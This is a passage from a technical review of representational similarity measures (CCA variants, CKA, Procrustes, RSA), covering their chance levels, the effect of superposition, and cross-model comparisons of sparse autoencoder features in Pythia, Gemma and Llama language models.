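Here $h_i$ is the list of values along the $i$-th canonical direction and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the original data. In the synthetic test this score stayed nearly constant as the share of noise grew. But PWCCA is no longer invariant to rotation, because rotating $X$ changes its individual columns and a sum of absolute values depends on the axes. For example, the absolute values of $(1,0)$ sum to 1, but after a rotation of 45 degrees they sum to 1.41. Kornblith and colleagues note this problem and show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations restores the invariance. The score then equals the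 share of variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains. PWCCA as published is therefore a poor substitute for SVCCA when testing whether features match up to a rotation, even though it handles noise better.

### Finding the corresponding layer

A measure might pass tests on planted transformations, which are artificial, and still fail on trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't need a planted answer. They trained the same architecture twice from different random starting points, then used each measure to find the layer in one network most similar to a given layer in the other. The two layers should be at the same depth. They ran the check on ten convolutional networks (a type built for images) with ten layers each, and on ten Transformer encoders with 12 sublayers each, trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of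 layers that each measure matched correctly, using residual stream activations for the Transformers.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |

The results in the left-hand column did much to damage SVCCA's reputation. Kornblith and colleagues left out the output layer, so random guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right about 11% of the time, and SVCCA did no better. They tried other truncation thresholds, but none revealed the layer structure.

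The ranking is different in the right-hand column, where SVCCA slightly outperforms linear CKA and all the measures do far better than a random guess among 12 sublayers. This is probably in part because all the Transformer layers have the same width and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, far more than the layers have dimensions. Language models are closer to this case than to the convolutional one, so the result for convolutional networks is a weak reason to dismiss SVCCA here.

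In the Transformer experiments, each sublayer rescales its channels separately after normalisation. This rescaling raised the accuracy of linear CKA from 78.6% to 95.6%, but CCA stayed at 85.3% because it is unaffected by the scale of individual channels. The scales evidently carried information that was consistent across training runs, which CCA misses. Kornblith and colleagues also found a difference in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers, which CKA detected but CCA could not.

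### Sensitivity and specificity

A measure can fail by being sensitive to differences that do not matter or insensitive to differences that do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested for both failures, mainly on BERT, an early Transformer language model. They compared PWCCA, linear CKA and the Procrustes distance, which they call "classical but often overlooked". They chose PWCCA to represent the CCA family because it performed far better than the plain averages.

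Specificity means not reacting to unimportant changes, such as a different random seed. In five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seeds, Ding and colleagues measured the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both. Under PWCCA, a model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did best, distinguishing the other model's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same model. The Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five apart.

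To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the rest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance it produced exceeded the distance between two models trained from different seeds. PWCCA detected the change when about 55% of the components were gone and accuracy had dropped from 80% to 75%. The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was down to 70%. CKA detected it only at 97%, when accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

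Ding and colleagues then scored both tests with a single number. They took the most accurate representation in a collection as the reference and computed the rank correlation between the others' distances from it and their losses in accuracy. For layers of different depth, on the sentiment task, the correlation was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA. For deleted components, it was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. PWCCA also led slightly, at 0.57, when the models differed only in the seed of their final training and were tested on misleading sentences outside the training distribution, so part of its sensitivity to seeds reflected real differences in behaviour. Over all the language tests, Procrustes averaged 0.58, slightly above the other two measures at 0.56 and 0.54. On the hardest test, a set of numerical reasoning problems, no measure got above 0.13.

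Ding and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple case. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, $a_i$ and $b_i$. The squared Procrustes distance is $\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$, so every difference counts according to its size. CCA ignores these differences. CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest singular values dominate it.

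Procrustes alignment computes the best rotation and avoided the worst failures on both sides, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test the rotation claim directly. The evidence is indirect, though, because Ding and colleagues judged the measures by whether they track a model's accuracy, and two layers can support equally accurate classifiers without being rotated copies of each other. Their study also did not include RSA.

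*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark that covers 24 measures, including SVCCA, RSA and Procrustes. It has six tests, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of the tests follow the approach of Ding and colleagues and check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. One checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. The other three divide models into groups, and models should be more similar within a group than across groups. The groups differ in the proportion of random labels they were trained on, the amount of altered input, or the shortcuts in their training data. A shortcut is an artificial cue to the correct label, and Klabunde and colleagues control how far each group relies on it by varying how often the cue is right.

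The shortcut test comes closest to the question of shared features, since the experimenters know which feature the models had reason to use. But like layer matching and the rank correlations used by Ding and colleagues, it only requires a measure to rank pairs of models correctly. A measure could pass all these tests without showing whether a score of 0.5 is above chance.

### Too few rows

Ding and colleagues report no PWCCA results for their image experiments because the layers had more dimensions than there were images, and CCA breaks down in this situation. Subtracting the column means puts every column of $n$ numbers in the same space of $n-1$ dimensions. If $X$ has $n-1$ or more columns and no redundancy among the rows, weighted sums of its columns can produce any column in that space, including every column of $Y$. All the canonical correlations are then 1 whatever $Y$ contains, even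 if both tables hold random numbers.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that every linearly invariant measure shares this problem. Let $X$ and $Y$ both have $n$ rows, at least as many columns, and full rank. Each can be extended with extra rows to a square invertible matrix, $X'$ or $Y'$. The map $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ then turns $X'$ into $Y'$, and therefore $X$ into $Y$, so such a measure cannot distinguish $X$ from $Y$.

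The breakdown begins well before that point. If $X$ has $p$ columns and $Y$ has $q$, their columns span subspaces of $p$ and $q$ dimensions inside the same space of $n-1$ dimensions. When $p+q$ exceeds $n-1$, the subspaces must overlap in at least $p+q-n+1$ dimensions, and each dimension of overlap gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated directions, in streams of 512 and 768 dimensions, at least 281 of the 512 correlations equal 1.

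### How much similarity chance produces

Even with plenty of rows, CCA finds some similarity in unrelated data, because it searches for the combinations that happen to agree. For independent Gaussian data, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\overline{\rho^2}\big] = \frac{\max(p,q)}{n-1}$$

provided that neither $p$ nor $q$ exceeds $n-1$. The formula follows from an identity that Kornblith and colleagues use: the squared canonical correlations add up to $\mathrm{tr}(P_X P_Y)$, where $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are the projections onto the spaces spanned by the centred columns of $X$ and $Y$. Now pair the rows at random and average over all possible pairings. The averaged $P_Y$ treats every row alike, so on the space of centred lists it can only be a multiple of the identity. Its trace is $q$ and the space has $n-1$ dimensions, so the multiple is $q/(n-1)$. The trace of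 the product is therefore $pq/(n-1)$ on average, and dividing by the number of correlations, $\min(p,q)$, gives the formula.

This argument does not use the Gaussian assumption, so the average over random pairings equals this value exactly for any two fixed sets of directions. For the hexagon in the previous section, which has six features in two dimensions, the formula gives 2/5, matching the 0.4 found there by averaging over all 720 pairings.

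For 4,796 pairs of features from streams with 512 and 768 dimensions, the chance level of the mean squared correlation is 768/4,795, or 0.16, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.4. For Gaussian data of this size, random matrix theory predicts a slightly lower mean correlation, about 0.37, and a largest correlation of about 0.68 among the 512. Random pairing can therefore produce a correlation of 0.65 in the best-aligned direction across two models. The chance level also depends on which summary a paper reports. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists both the mean and the mean square as standard choices, and the same unrelated data score more than twice as high on the mean as on the mean square.

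The chance level is much lower when only one direction on each side enters the comparison. The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its expected absolute value is about

$$\mathbb{E}\,|r| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

For 4,796 pairs this is 0.012, against 0.37 for the full comparison. SVCCA's chance level can fall anywhere between the two, because it depends on how many directions the truncation keeps. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses a version of SVCCA that always keeps the top ten components on each side and averages the squared correlations. With 4,796 rows, its chance level would be only 10/4,795, or 0.002, but the score would describe only ten of the 512 directions. A reader therefore needs to know how many directions were kept to interpret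 an SVCCA score.

The rotation-invariant measures have chance levels too. For independent Gaussian data whose directions all have equal variance, linear CKA comes to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(n+p)(n+q)}}$$

The table compares the measures for streams of 512 and 768 dimensions. "Typical correlation" is the square root of the mean square.

| Pairs | CCA, mean square | CCA, typical correlation | Linear CKA | One direction per side |
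|---|---|---|---|---|
| 769 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.018 |
| 4,796 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The dependence on width may explain why plain CCA did worse than guessing on the convolutional networks. Their layers differ in width, and the score expected by chance rises with the width of the wider layer in a pair, so a wide layer tends to score as similar to every other layer. The Transformers' layers are all equally wide, so this bias cannot favour the wrong layer.

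CKA also approaches 1 when there are few rows. Fifty unrelated pairs in these streams would score about 0.92. Unlike CCA's failure, this score is in a sense correct. Fifty random directions are nearly perpendicular in 512 dimensions, and also in 768, so any pairing of the two sets matches quite well up to a rotation. The Procrustes score behaves the same way, so a good rotational fit for a few dozen features is not evidence that they correspond. This does not happen with 4,796 pairs, which are too many directions, and the Procrustes score of unrelated data is then at most about $\sqrt{512/4795}$, or 0.33.

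Unlike SVCCA, RSA has an average score of exactly zero under random pairing, whatever the dimensions and the number of features, because each distance in one set is equally likely to be paired with any distance in the other. An RSA score of 0.2 can therefore be stronger evidence of a match than an SVCCA score of 0.4.

### Correcting a score for chance

With the chance level $s_0$ known, a simple correction puts unrelated data at 0 and a perfect match at 1:

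$$s_{\mathrm{adj}} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

If $Y$ has only one column, the squared canonical correlation is the $R^2$ of an ordinary regression, and this formula gives the adjusted $R^2$ that statistical software reports. For the 4,796 pairs above, the correction lowers a mean square of 0.5 to 0.40.

Maurice Bartlett's classical significance test estimates how many canonical correlations exceed what random data would give. Morcos and colleagues describe it as an alternative to projection weighting but set it aside because the repeated computation it requires takes too many resources. For CKA, Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator for the quantity in the numerator, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the bias of CKA itself.

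Shuffling works for every measure and requires no assumption about the data. It involves keeping both sets of directions, pairing them at random many times, and computing the score each time. The average of these scores is the chance level, and their spread shows how unusual the real score is. Lan and colleagues compare their scores with random pairings of this kind. For RSA, it is important to shuffle the features rather than the individual distances, because the distances are far from independent. Each of the 4,796 features takes part in 4,795 of the about 11.5 million pairwise distances. If a standard significance test treated the distances as independent, almost any correlation would appear significant.

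However, scoring above random pairing is only weak evidence that individual features match. Suppose that the features of both models fall into a few broad topics, and that features on the same topic have similar directions. If each feature were paired with a random one from the same topic in the other model, RSA would probably score far above chance, and so would SVCCA if its cut-off kept mainly the directions that separate the topics. Yet hardly any feature would be paired with its true partner. A stricter baseline would shuffle partners only within a topic, and a score above that baseline would be evidence that individual features match.

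## How superposition changes the scores

Two models of the same width can represent the same features and still not be rotations of each other. Suppose a network has to store four equally frequent and equally important features in two dimensions. It can use two pairs of opposite directions, as the toy network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues did at 80% sparsity. One network might put feature 1 opposite feature 2, and feature 3 opposite feature 4. A second network, trained from another random start, might put feature 1 opposite feature 3, and feature 2 opposite feature 4. By symmetry, both arrangements work equally well.

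No rotation maps one set of directions onto the other, because features 1 and 2 are 180 degrees apart in the first network and 90 degrees apart in the second. No other linear map does either, since linear maps can't send opposite directions to perpendicular ones. Even when each feature is paired with its correct counterpart, the Procrustes score and the mean canonical correlation between the two sets are only 0.5, and RSA is −0.5. Four features can be split into opposite pairs in three ways. If the second network learns one of these at random, RSA is 1 a third of the time and −0.5 otherwise, so it averages zero, as it does when features are paired at random across the networks.

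### What the scores measure when features are shared

Liu and colleagues worked out this effect in general, for measures applied to the activations that two models produce on the same inputs. In their notation $y = Az$, with $n$ features and $m$ dimensions, the two models have the same $z$ but different matrices, $A_a$ and $A_b$. In their version of RSA, the similarity of two inputs $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of the responses:

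$$y_i^\top y_j = z_i^\top A^\top A\, z_j = z_i^\top G z_j, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent and that the features are white, meaning that they have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. RSA correlates the inner products from one model with those from the other. Because the features have mean zero, so do the inner products, and their covariance is just the average of their product. Averaging over $z_j$ replaces $z_j z_j^\top$ with the identity matrix, and averaging over $z_i$ then leaves a trace:

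$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i^\top G_a z_j)(z_i^\top G_b z_j)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^\top G_a G_b z_i\big] = \mathrm{tr}(G_a G_b)$$

The same steps give variances of $\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)$. With many inputs, the RSA score therefore tends to

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

Linear CKA tends to the same value, because the centring step has no effect on features whose mean is already zero.

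$G$ is the Gram matrix of the feature directions, so the score equals 1 only if the directions in the two models agree up to a rotation and a uniform scaling. Although the score is computed from activations, it depends only on the arrangement of the directions in each model, not on the features themselves.

### One hundred features in ten dimensions

How low the score falls depends on how different the two arrangements are. Liu and colleagues take $A_a$ and $A_b$ to be independent random matrices with Gaussian entries. On average, $\mathrm{tr}(G_a G_b)$ is then $nm^2$ and $\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)$ is $nm(m+n+1)$, which gives

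$$s \approx \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

When there are many more features ($n$) than dimensions ($m$), the score is roughly $m/n$. Two models that store the same 100 features in ten dimensions score only 10/111, or about 0.09.

Even this 0.09 comes only from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold each feature's inner product with itself, always a positive number. Off the diagonal, the sign of an inner product in one model is unrelated to its sign in the other, so the contributions cancel on average. Lan and colleagues apply RSA to decoder directions, comparing distances only between different features. This excludes the diagonal, so for independent arrangements the expected score is zero, even if the two models share all their features and every pair is correct. CKA on the decoder directions would give about 0.09 here, but it would also give about 0.09 for 100 random pairs in ten dimensions.

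Superposition also lowers the scores of measures that allow any linear map. The first model's activations retain only $m$ of the $n$ dimensions of feature space, so a linear regression on them can explain only the part of the second model's activations that lies within those $m$ dimensions. For random matrices, that share is $m/n$ on average. The mean squared canonical correlation also averages $m/n$. The table shows both formulas for 100 shared features.

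| Dimensions | RSA and linear CKA | Regression $R^2$ and CCA, mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With 100 dimensions, neither model compresses anything, and an invertible linear map relates their activations. The CCA score is therefore perfect, but the RSA and CKA scores are still 0.50 because the random directions are not perpendicular and the angles between them differ between the two models.

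Liu and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs, using 200 pairs of random matrices for each setting. Between 2 and 64 features were active on each input. The simulated scores closely followed the predictions for RSA, CKA and regression, and rose steadily with the number of dimensions. They estimated that recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ takes roughly $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions. For eight active features this is about 39 dimensions, where the formula gives RSA and CKA scores of 0.04. With five times as many dimensions, the features should be easy to recover, but the scores are still only 0.16.

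Whiteness is the less realistic of the two main assumptions, since some features of text are far more frequent than others. If feature $i$ has variance $c_i$, the calculation still works, but an effective number of features takes the place of $n$:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

Suppose that ten of the 100 features have variance 1 and the other ninety have variance 0.01. Then $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about 12, and the score in ten dimensions rises from 0.09 to 0.44. Superposition may therefore lower the score for real activations less than their number of features suggests, but the score then mostly describes the few strongest features.

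### When sharing fewer features gives a higher score

A uniformly low score would be harmless if it still ranked pairs of models correctly, but Liu and colleagues show that it need not. They give each model $l$ features and let $u$ be the fraction that the two models share. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected score is

$$s \approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a m_b}{(m_a+l+1)(m_b+l+1)}}$$

The score is the overlap $u$, which the researcher wants to know, multiplied by a factor that depends only on compression. Two 50-dimensional models that share half of their 100 features score 0.17, while two ten-dimensional models that share all 100 score only 0.09.

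In one simulation, Liu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 features, fixed the first model's width at three times the yardstick and varied the second's between one and three times. At every level of sparsity they tried, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them but had a more compressed second model. For example, when 50 features are active at once, the yardstick is 150 dimensions. The formula then gives a score of 0.22 for a pair that shares 70% of its features if both models have about 450 dimensions, but only 0.20 for a pair that shares all of them if the second model has 150.

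Superposition also complicates the evidence that larger models converge. A wider model can store the same features with less interference, so its scores against other wide models would rise even if the features never changed. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a natural explanation for the reported convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers some support from real SAE dictionaries. Across 30 representations from language, text-embedding and image models, the SAE directions had consistently smaller inner products in wider spaces, while the raw embeddings showed no such pattern. The paper also cites work by Fabian Gröger and co-authors in which the convergence trend disappears for CKA and some other measures after controlling for width and depth.

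### Comparing neurons one by one

Superposition lowers the scores of measures that match individual neurons even more. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) analyses the soft matching score, which pairs the neurons of two networks without mixing them. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best match has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. The correlation also falls when neurons in both networks mix the same number of features but group them differently. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each neuron shares one of its two features with its best match, and the correlation is 0.5.

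The next experiment used pairs of toy networks trained to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. For the features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's weights had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network. This confirms that the networks assign features to neurons differently, but they could still match up to a rotation, because rotating one network's hidden space would also lower the neuron-by-neuron correlations.

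### Recovering the features before comparing them

Compressed sensing can avoid this problem. Where its guarantees hold, an exact recovery method returns the same $z$ from both models, apart from the order and sign of the features. Longon and colleagues note that the permutation score between the recovered features is then exactly 1. An SAE is not an exact recovery method, so its performance has to be tested empirically.

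Liu and colleagues began with the easiest case, in which the SAE learns from the true feature values. They generated 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active on each input, and trained the SAE to output their values from the compressed activations. Averaged over 50 random seeds, this restored alignment between the two systems' latents, while the alignment of their raw activations stayed low. For 32 active features, the yardstick is 111 dimensions, at which the formula gives raw RSA and CKA scores of about 0.10. They report that the result extends to ordinary SAEs, which are trained without the true features. However, these SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and as many active latents as active features, and neither number is known for a language model.

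In the toy networks that Longon and colleagues trained, SAE latents matched the true features better than neurons did at every network size. Replacing neurons with latents sharply raised the soft matching score for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and the score approached 1 in the larger networks. The score fell for networks with eight neurons, probably because two networks that small represent few of the same features, which would make a low score correct.

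Trained networks have no true features to check against, so a researcher can only observe whether alignment rises. Longon and colleagues trained two ResNet50 networks and two vision transformers from different seeds on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and fitted SAEs to an intermediate and a deep layer of each. Soft-matching scores were higher between latents than between neurons in both layers of the transformers and in the deep layer of ResNet50, but lower in ResNet50's intermediate layer. They suggest that intermediate features are simpler and already fairly well separated, so the SAE's errors lower the score more than further separation raises it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also acknowledge that an SAE might raise alignment by constructing new representations instead of undoing superposition.

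Their regression results are more mixed. One network's latents usually predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Only the source network needs an SAE for this, because a linear map can recombine separated features into any arrangement. The latents of a ResNet50 and a vision transformer also predicted human brain responses to photographs better than the networks' neurons did, by 13.9% and 3.5% respectively in the subject they report in detail. But when one network's latents were used to predict the other's latents, the score fell below the neuron-to-neuron baseline in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and to redundant latents. SAE instability may also contribute, because two SAEs trained on the same activations do not find all the same latents.

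Liu and colleagues, in contrast, found that latents were better aligned than raw activations in pretrained vision and language models. Their vision experiment used CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINO, which learned from images alone. They compared 630 pairs of layer outputs on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using SAEs with twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions and 64 active at a time. A total of 630 pairs implies 36 layer outputs, probably 24 from CLIP and 12 from DINO. If so, only 288 pairs compare CLIP with DINO, and the others compare two layers of the same model.

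The training method may explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs in each vision pair together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j \in \{a,b\}} \lVert y_i - D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_j y_j)\rVert^2$$

up to averaging. $E_j$ is the encoder for layer $j$ and $D_i$ the decoder for layer $i$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, latents computed from one layer have to reconstruct the other. This directly rewards agreement between the two sets of latents, so some of the extra alignment is built in. Scoring on 10,000 held-out photographs guards against memorisation, but not against this effect. The SAEs that Longon and colleagues trained separately are closer to the situation of Lan and colleagues, who compare dictionaries trained without reference to each other.

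### Agreement between nearest neighbours

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* uses nearest neighbours instead of regression to measure whether two models represent the same inputs as similar. For each input, it finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The main experiment used random samples of 1,000 captioned photographs, so unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours. Each of the 30 representations had its own TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 32 to 128 were active, depending on the type of model.

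Agreement was usually higher between SAE latents than between the original representations, especially when one model processed text and the other images. The few exceptions were weak and mostly involved models of the same modality. Gains were also small among language models and among text-embedding models, where agreement was already very high.

With 100 neighbours instead of ten, however, agreement consistently fell when latents replaced the original representations. One hundred is a tenth of the sample, so this version tests fairly large-scale geometry. The paper's explanation is that the inner product of two activation vectors is the sum of a signal from their shared features, interference between different features, and noise. When inputs share many features, the signal dominates, so models with the same features agree on close neighbours. For less similar inputs, interference and noise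 matter more, and these depend on each model's dictionary. This explains why the original representations might agree only locally, but it is less clear why the latents, which should contain less interference, do worse at the larger scale.

The paper reports CKA and SVCCA scores for the latents without interpreting them. SAE latents are never negative and mostly zero, so they all lie in the same corner of the space, which could affect the scores whether or not the features agree. This objection applies equally to the CKA and RSA scores that Liu and colleagues computed on latents, although recovery is easier to verify in their simulations because the true features are known. The objection does not apply to decoder directions, whose coordinates can have either sign.

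A second experiment matched latents one to one, using the permutation that maximises their overall correlation, then repeated the matching after shuffling one model's inputs. The real correlation exceeded the shuffled average by thousands of standard deviations, mostly because the shuffled scores vary so little. The result rules out independence between the two sets of latents, but it does not show that most latents have a close counterpart.

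### Shared features and related arrangements

Recovering the latents removes $A$ from the comparison. Agreement between latents is therefore evidence that models share features, but it is not evidence for or against a rotation relating their feature directions. These studies compare responses to shared inputs, whereas Lan and colleagues compare decoder weights, which estimate the columns of $A$.

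The low scores for raw activations do not refute the rotation claim either, because the calculations assume that the two matrices are independent, and trained models may well have related ones. Interference is most harmful between features that are often active together. Two models trained on similar text encounter similar combinations of features, so both may learn to keep the same features apart. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume dissimilar projections. Longon and colleagues cite evidence that different networks contain neurons with similar responses, and suggest that networks may converge on similar arrangements.

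A simple model covers the cases between independence and an exact rotation. Suppose that, after the best rotation, the entries of $A_b$ have a correlation of $\rho$ with those of $A_a$. Let $s_0 = m/(m+n+1)$ be the score for independent matrices. The expected score is then

$$s \approx s_0 + \rho^2(1 - s_0)$$

For 100 features in ten dimensions, $\rho^2 = 0.5$ raises the score from 0.09 to 0.55. The correction for chance in the previous section turns $s$ back into $\rho^2$. Correlating only the inner products between different features gives $\rho^2$ without correction, because this leaves out the diagonal. RSA on decoder directions does nearly the same, so an RSA score clearly above zero indicates that the two arrangements are related. Sharing the features would not by itself produce such a score.

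## Cross-model measurements of paired SAE features

Lan and colleagues compared the decoder directions of paired latents in four pairs of language models. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, but in three pairs their residual streams differ in width.

| Models | Layers | Stream dimensions | SAE latents | Tokens used for pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 6 and 12 | 512 and 768 | 32,768 each | 30,000 |
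| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 18 and 26 | 2,048 and 2,304 | 16,384 each | 22,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 26 and 42 | 2,304 and 3,584 | 16,384 each | 22,500 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 32 each | 4,096 each | 65,536 and 32,768 | 10,000 |

For these comparisons, Lan and colleagues used SAEs that other groups had trained. EleutherAI trained the Pythia SAEs on 8.2 billion tokens, with 16 latents active on each token. Lan and colleagues then paired the latents using 30,000 tokens of web text, a small sample for SAEs with 32,768 latents each. At 16 active latents per token, a latent fires about 15 times on average in this sample. Some latents fire far more often, so many others must fire only a few times or not at all.

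### From correlations to a score

Lan and colleagues match each latent of the smaller model with its best-correlated latent in the larger one, as described earlier. They exclude a pair if any of the five tokens that most strongly activate either latent is a punctuation mark, space, line break or padding token. They also drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and latents that share a partner. They then compute SVCCA and RSA on the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, and repeat this for random pairings of the same directions, usually 100 of them.

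The p-value is the share of random pairings that score at least as high as the real one. If it is below 0.05, Lan and colleagues regard the similarity as statistically meaningful and call the paired features "analogous". The label applies to the whole set, so a badly matched pair in a high-scoring set would still count as analogous.

The token filters remove most of the latents. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 of 32,768 latents pass the filters, and the rule against shared partners reduces these to 4,796. Lan and colleagues added the punctuation filter after noticing that pairs of latents that fire on punctuation greatly lowered the scores. They suggest that a model may use a punctuation mark to store information about the words before it. One latent might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because it tracks names, while another might fire on the exclamation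 mark in "that cat ate!" because it tracks food. Activation correlation could pair these latents even though they represent different things.

This explanation is plausible, but choosing a filter because it raises the score makes that score harder to interpret. The filter can't create agreement by itself, since it uses only tokens, not decoder directions. However, it discards most latents, so the scores describe only the kinds it keeps.

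The rule against shared partners usually affects the scores less. When several latents share a partner, their different directions in one model all correspond to one direction in the other, which Lan and colleagues compare to collapsing a ball into a point. Removing these cases slightly raised most scores and lowered a few. The exception was the SVCCA score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, which rose from 0.03 to 0.35.

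The counts Lan and colleagues list for individual layers are somewhat lower than the 20% they call typical. The counts average 13% for the two Pythia models and 18% for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, and the lowest is 6%.

### Scores by model pair

In Pythia, the scores were highest in the middle of both networks. Layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model, counting from 0, were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one, while the smaller model's last layer was more similar to the larger model's later layers. Almost all of the 55 layer pairs that exclude layer 0 had p-values of 0.01 or less for both SVCCA and RSA. Layer 0 did not score significantly above chance against any layer, including layer 0 of the other model. Lan and colleagues suggest that it may contain few meaningful features.

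A comparison of four layers of Gemma-1-2B with six layers of Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern. Middle layers again scored highest, and layer 17 of Gemma-1-2B was closer to the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. Layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B had very low scores throughout. Almost all p-values were again 0.01 or less.

The clearest figures come from comparing layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, both near the middle of their models. The paired features had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195, while random pairings averaged 0.009 and 0.0004. Because of the computing time, Lan and colleagues ran only ten random pairings, at a single pair of layers. With ten pairings, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is so large that this limit hardly matters.

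If at most 30% of the 16,384 latents survive, there are fewer than 5,000 pairs, in streams of 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions. By the formula for random pairings, plain CCA would then give a mean squared correlation of at least 0.73 by chance. The chance level for the SVCCA score is only 0.009, so the score must rest on far fewer directions than the streams have.

For the Llama models, Lan and colleagues compared only layer 25, a fairly late one, because the library they used had only one SAE for Llama 3. After filtering, 7% of the Llama 3.1 latents remained. Their activation correlation averaged 0.66, and their SVCCA score was 0.3, about the same as for late layers of Pythia and Gemma. This model pair is the least informative of the four because it has the smallest token sample, the smallest share of latents left after filtering, and only one layer.

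The Pythia results do not seem to depend much on the text used for pairing. Scores were similar with 40,000 tokens from either of two web collections and with 90,000 tokens, apart from an anomaly at layer 3. The choice of SAEs matters more. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 1% of what EleutherAI used, typically only 2–4% of pairs passed the filters. Compared across the two Pythia models at two sets of widths, these SAEs had moderately high SVCCA scores for some layers but very low RSA scores. Outside the four main pairs, scores were higher between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and much lower between Pythia-70m and a copy with random weights.

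### Concept groups

Lan and colleagues also scored smaller sets of latents that respond to related words. They asked GPT-4 for lists of keywords on topics such as emotions and countries, removed ambiguous words by hand, and selected the latents with a keyword among the five tokens that activated them most strongly. The table gives their results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The average for shuffled partners is in brackets, and for RSA it rounds to zero in every group.

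| Group | Pythia pairs | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma pairs | Gemma SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
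| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

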